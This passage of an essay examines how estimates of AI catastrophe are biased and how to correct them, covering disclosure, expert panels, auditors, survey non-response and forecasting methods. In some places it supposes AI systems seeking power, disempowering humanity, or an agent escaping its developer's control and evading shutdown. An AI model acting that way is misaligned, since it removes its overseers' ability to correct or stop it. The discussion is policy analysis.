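Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar events in the past, but they find none similar enough. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one will happen, but nobody has a theory like that for technology and politics. The third is to ask people to trust your judgment, which they think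 still requires one of the other two. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. When they read the forecasters' explanations, Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

A reader of their essay added that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids without counting the chance that we would deflect one, whereas estimates for AI mix the danger with people's efforts to prevent it. The two are hard to separate because companies also try to make AI controllable so that customers will buy it. Two experts who both say 10% may therefore mean quite different things.

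Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers are much less reliable than they look. But they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and they think the evidence is better on some questions than on others. They accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, and that someone who has done this well deserves some trust about later ones. So parts of the case for danger can be tested in the ordinary way, even if the final probability can't.

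The best reply to them is that a government can't avoid relying on some estimate. If it leaves AI alone, it is acting as though the danger is too small to justify restrictions. It may not need an exact figure, however. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a safety measure would halve the chance of it. The measure is worth its price if:

probability of catastrophe × 50% × $100 trillion > cost of the measure

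If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth having as long as the probability is above 0.02%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the specialists' median of 3% are both well above that, so you wouldn't need to know which group was right. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 2%. You would then need to know who was right, because only the specialists' median would justify the measure.

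Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because, if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny, invented probability will seem to justify drastic action, as in Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward is enough reason to believe in God. This worry is serious for the $10 billion measure too, because nobody can reliably tell a chance of 0.02% from a chance of 0.002%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. Another reader reasonably asked whether policies should also do some good if the danger is high, and pointed out that if the probabilities are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

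#### Do forecasters have a reason to aim high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the way forecasts are scored inflates them. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure of the right figure should report the higher end of the range. More exactly, as they explain in a note, the rule rewards people for reporting the average of the figures they consider possible, which may be much higher than the middle one. For example, someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report the average, 3.7%, rather than the middle figure, 1%.

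But this isn't clearly a bias. If you had to insure against the event, you would need to use a probability of 3.7%, because the one-in-three chance that the danger is 10% would account for most of your expected losses. The average would mislead people only if they took it for the forecaster's best guess at the right figure.

#### Who has to justify their estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons estimates might be too high. They admit that estimates could also be too low, but they find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive and leave them aside because people were using high estimates to argue for restrictions on AI. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

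This is a sensible principle about who has to justify a law, but it is not evidence about which way the estimates are wrong, just as the presumption of innocence is not evidence that a particular defendant is innocent. Low estimates can also influence laws. If Congress stopped states from regulating AI because it thought the danger was exaggerated, the people with low estimates would have to justify them.

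## How can these biases be corrected?

Each kind of bias needs its own remedy. A specialist who entered the field because she was already worried about AI won't become more typical by selling her shares in AI companies. A random sample of AI engineers would avoid that problem, but everyone in it would still earn a living from AI.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

*The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, says that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy relies on disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort, excludes nobody and seems to let readers decide for themselves how much to discount what they read.

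Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of jars of coins and earned more the closer they came. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration.

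Disclosure gave the advisers two reasons to exaggerate more. They expected the guessers to discount their advice, so they inflated it to compensate. They also felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both effects in later experiments.

The first effect could easily occur in the debate over AI risk. If a specialist believes the risk is 10% and expects readers to halve any figure she gives, she can bring them to 10% by saying 20%. Readers who don't halve it will end up with an estimate twice her own. A developer who believes the risk is 0.1% and expects readers to suspect him of understating it has a similar reason to say 0.01%.

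Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit its side effects outside the laboratory. But *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Most biased AI experts presumably believe what they say, so disclosure would probably help their readers less.

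In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition probably does less to reduce bias in forecasts of extinction, because clients never find out whose forecast was best.

A patient who learns that a doctor has a conflict of interest may feel more pressure to accept the doctor's advice, since refusing it would look like an accusation. This known side effect of disclosure matters less for reports on AI, because someone reading one at home doesn't face that pressure.

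Disclosure is most useful when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an editor who can send an article to an extra reviewer or a government that can require someone to sell their shares.

### How Britain handled Ian Hogarth's investments

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new AI taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. He owned parts of several companies whose products the taskforce might assess. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed to do:

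- He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, along with shares in a fourth company, Faculty, that the government hadn't considered a conflict.
- He arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, which he still held.
- He took no part in purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He promised not to share non-public information from his government work with outside interests.

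The sale price was clever because it was set at what the shares had been worth when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from the sale by doing anything in between that made the companies more valuable. If a holding worth $1 million in June 2023 had risen to $3 million by the time he sold it, he would still have received $1 million. Given how much Anthropic's value has risen since, giving up those shares must have been expensive.

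The government's original announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, also treated investments in companies that made safety tools as conflicts of interest, along with investments in companies that built models. This was sensible because companies that sell protection against AI benefit when governments take the danger seriously, as critics of Dan Hendrycks pointed out a year later.

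Some ties remained. Hogarth stayed at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to keep out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He could also keep an indirect interest in such companies as a passive minority investor in a fund. Selling shares also couldn't change his opinions. Two months before his appointment, he had published a Financial Times essay calling for slowing the race to "God-like AI".

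Divestment and recusal work best when an interest is easy to separate from the job, such as when an official owns shares in one company or has a stake in one contract. AI risk specialists can't divest themselves of their training, and if they recused themselves from every question that affected the importance of AI risk, they would have no work left.

### Independence rules for expert panels

Governments now get much of their advice on AI from panels of experts. Three of the most prominent are the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI, and the group behind the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the British government commissioned.

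The UN panel relies mostly on disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires candidates and sitting members to declare financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality. It excludes UN employees, but not employees of AI developers. No more than two of the 40 members may share an employer or a nationality, and the UN's *Open Call for Candidates* describes the posts as unpaid.

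The EU panel has a stricter rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can't be employees of an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one, if that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interests that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close relatives. The Commission publishes the declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

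| | UN panel | EU panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The European Commission, after an open call | The chair had authority over the choice of writers and senior advisers |
| What the public can see | No individual declarations of interest as of July 2026 | Every member's declaration | Not the conflicts assessment for a contract with the chair's institute |
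| Money | Members work unpaid, and three governments and a private fund support the panel | The Commission pays members for tasks that its AI Office requests | The British government gave the chair's institute £720,000 to employ staff |

The UN panel has had the most criticism. After its first report came out in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this wasn't evidence of capture. In September, Byline Times (2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest, after the outlet exposed the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

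Other international bodies offer models. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee that can make members step aside. They themselves disclose that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and their publisher discloses that it has received money from the Omidyar Network.

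A panel may also need protection from government influence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving a UN panel member whom Russia had nominated. The UN's FAQ says the panel's findings don't need UN approval. That would be an advantage over the IPCC, whose member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the founding resolution didn't specify how the panel would set its working rules, because governments couldn't agree on them.

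#### What the rules leave out

The EU's ban applies to current jobs and contracts, so it doesn't exclude Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, two panel members who used to work for OpenAI. The ban also doesn't prevent the panel from being homogeneous. The European Commission's list of members includes many risk specialists, such as Marius Hobbhahn, Adam Gleave and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They may be excellent choices, but limiting how many members come from one country won't ensure that a panel includes well-informed sceptics. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about the UN report. Its emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members of the UN panel, and it doesn't explain how that panel chose its priorities.

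The three bodies also share a member, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) traces how these and other roles overlap. In 2025 the British government gave Mila, the institute Bengio founded, a contract to employ the Report's staff, and did not open it to competition. The government assessed the conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked it to publish the assessment, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed.

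Bengio also advises the Alignment Project, a British research fund that granted up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government said that advisers don't choose who gets grants, but didn't answer a question about how the advisers declare their interests. Kahl, who accuses nobody of misconduct, objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered how the roles interact.

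The overlap also means that the same warning from all three bodies would count as fewer than three independent judgements.

### Who pays the auditors?

Panels mostly review evidence that others have collected, much of it from AI developers, whereas outside auditors could collect their own. Reuters reported this month that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) had already raised the question of who would choose such watchdogs. The companies will do the hiring, so they will presumably also pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits.

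An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The experiments by Moore and colleagues showed that people with such ties can come to believe their own lenient judgements. A partial remedy from finance is to stop firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audit. That removes one reason to please the client, but the client still pays the audit fee.

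A better remedy is to stop clients from choosing and paying their own auditors. A team that included the economist Esther Duflo tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear which mattered most.

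AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a government agency could assign the auditors. Amodei has proposed that the government license evaluators. This would keep out incompetent ones, but if companies could still choose among licensed evaluators, they could pick the most lenient. AI auditors also need access to unreleased models, and a company that can refuse access next time can pressure its auditor even if somebody else pays the fee.

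### Hearing from people who didn't volunteer

Self-selection requires changes to who gives an opinion. Random sampling controls who receives an invitation, payment persuades more of those people to accept, and a follow-up of non-respondents shows how different the rest are. Surveyors can then combine the two groups:

Estimate for everyone invited = (response rate × result among respondents) + (non-response rate × result in the follow-up)

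In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% of those invited replied, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Suppose a follow-up survey paid the other researchers well to reply and found that only 25% of them gave such outcomes that high a chance. The estimate for everyone invited would then be (15% × 38%) + (85% × 25%), or about 27%.

But this only gives a more accurate picture of what researchers think after a few minutes' reflection. Finding out what people conclude after studying AI risk requires paying outsiders to study it.

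#### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's argument

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, broke the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Open Philanthropy later paid $231,000 for superforecasters at the company Good Judgment to review his report and make their own estimates, which they did by May 2023.

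| Step | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in very harmful ways, causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
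| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the first three steps of the argument gives 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three steps, the figures are 0.5% and 25%. So the outsiders thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that dangerous systems would be built, but far less likely that those systems would defeat humanity.

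(All six of the superforecasters' figures multiply to about 0.2%, not 1%. This can happen when you combine people's answers before multiplying. If one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each, the averages multiply to 25%, but the average of their own products is 41%.)

These results are evidence against the idea that only people who were already worried find Carlsmith's opening steps plausible. The review also shows that a funder can pay for an independent opinion and get a different answer from the one it might have preferred. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, and the reviewers' overall estimate was a fifth of his.

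However, the review didn't produce agreement. Carlsmith, who had raised his estimate to over 10% by 2022, moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, and already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Those are reasonable replies, but a specialist could give the same ones to almost any outsiders who disagreed.

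The superforecasters' answers also depended on the question. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. People who enjoy forecasting contests are self-selected too, so they aren't neutral outsiders. A stricter version would draw names at random from several professions, such as engineering, history and accident investigation, and pay enough that few people refused.

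### Making it costly to believe what you like

Motivated reasoning is hard to remove because people rarely notice it. Forecasts that resolve soon can restrain it by showing people when they are wrong, but it is hard to find short-term questions that bear on extinction. In one small test, researchers interviewed experts to find such questions, then asked eight superforecasters how informative the answers would be. The superforecasters judged the questions that would resolve by 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative about extinction from AI by 2100 as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. They didn't yet have the answers, so the test shows only which questions they expected to be useful.

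#### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

For questions that won't resolve in time, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, as the 2022 tournament did. This scores people on how well they predict another group's forecasts. If you expect the other group to study the evidence and aim for the truth, your best strategy is to do the same. When Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues tried this on questions with checkable answers, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes.

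But reciprocal scoring can't correct a bias that everyone expects everyone else to have. Suppose you think the chance of extinction is 10%, but you expect the other group to say 1%. You will earn the bonus by saying 1%, even if you are right. Likewise, a sceptic who expects to be compared with worried specialists will earn it by giving a higher number than they believe. Organisers therefore need to ask separately for people's own estimates, which remain unscored.

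The behavioural economist Dražen Prelec devised another method, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of specialists put the risk below 1%, but specialists on average predicted that only 10% would. That answer is three times as common as predicted, so everyone who gave it receives a bonus (the logarithm of three, in Prelec's formula).

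The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. If you hold an unusual opinion, you will probably think it is more common than other people do, so you should expect them to underestimate it. Honesty is then the best strategy if others are honest too, under certain assumptions, including that the group is large and shares the same background beliefs. This could encourage specialists to report estimates they would otherwise hide because they seem disreputable, but those honest estimates could still be biased.

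#### Saying what would change your mind

People can also write down in advance what would change their minds. A useful statement includes an observation, a date and a new estimate. For example, a specialist who puts the risk at 20% might write, "If AI agents run most large companies' computer systems in 2029 without a serious loss of control, I'll go down to 12%." A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% might promise to raise that to 2% if an agent escapes its developer's control and evades shutdown for a month. Both would find it harder to decide later that the evidence had never mattered.

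The sceptics and worried specialists who debated AI in 2023 made many such statements. Their questions run until 2030, so it is too early to know whether they will all change their minds by as much as they said. An outside organisation could keep a public register of these promises and ask people for new estimates when each date arrives.

### Paying for disagreement

Specialists who have the same donors and read the same work may need money from elsewhere to develop different ideas. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was supporting 60 projects, according to Kahl. This mix of funders makes researchers less dependent on any single donor. But a new fund that relied on the same few advisers as the old ones could still end up supporting the same opinions.

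A funder can also pay people to challenge its own assumptions. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest asked for essays that could change the funder's views on when transformative AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. The contest was a smaller successor to one run by the Future Fund, which had collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) reports that 135 people or teams entered and six shared $225,000.

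Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less. One of the two top essays argued that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, because interest rates would otherwise be much higher. The other argued that human evolution isn't evidence that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable and harder to control. Another winner argued that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for the organisers of the 2022 tournament, whose results he called the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI.

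When a reader asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy was now, Schukraft replied that its staff held a range of views, but that he wouldn't say the winning essays had moved the judges "a ton". The judges had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a position they disagreed with.

This could mean that the essays were unconvincing or that the judges were too attached to their own views. Several readers thought some of the winners were weak. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, and he complained that nobody could tell which of its points the judges had found useful. (Markets have since become far more excited about AI, which suggests that their calm in 2023 wasn't very informative.)

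A better contest would have each judge record an estimate before and after reading every finalist, and publish both with reasons. Some judges should be sceptics with no ties to the funder. Even then, a prize mostly rewards people who already have an argument. Sempere complained that nobody had spent years looking for the best case against worrying. $225,000 would pay only one or two researchers for a year, so employing a small team of sceptics for five years would address this more directly.

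### Does excluding people with a stake go too far?

The simplest way to avoid conflicts of interest is to exclude people who have them. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties doubted that the EU could manage its panel's conflicts, because AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic research. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report even if the panel that wrote it is highly competent.

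But people with a stake often know the most. A developer's staff usually spend far longer with its unreleased models than outside testers do. When the EU was designing its panel, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, pointed out that expertise on AI risk is scarce worldwide. If the EU had excluded everyone whose salary or grants depend on AI being important, it would have had few qualified candidates left.

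Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the group. When people's random errors are independent, the squared error of their average is typically:

(shared bias)² + (one person's random error)² ÷ number of people

Suppose insiders' estimates of some percentage are 5 points too high on average and vary randomly by about 5 points. Outsiders have no shared bias but know less, so their estimates vary by about 10 points.

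| People in the group | Typical error of insiders' average | Typical error of outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 30 | 5.1 points | 1.8 points |

A minister who can ask only one person should ask an insider, but a panel of 30 does much better if its members are outsiders, because adding more insiders doesn't remove the bias they share. In practice, outsiders may share biases too, which would reduce their advantage.

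Panels can also use insiders' knowledge without giving insiders a vote. Under the EU's rules, its panel can hold hearings with interested parties but must publish the names of those who took part and the hearings' conclusions. An engineer from an AI company can therefore explain a test to the panel, while members without a stake decide what the test means.

None of these remedies can provide feedback on an event that hasn't happened, but parts of the argument can be tested before then. For example, if AI systems seeking power caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would settle Carlsmith's fourth step. But the fifth step, whether humanity would then lose control permanently, contributed most to making the superforecasters' total lower than his. If humanity did lose control permanently, it would be too late to correct anyone's estimate.
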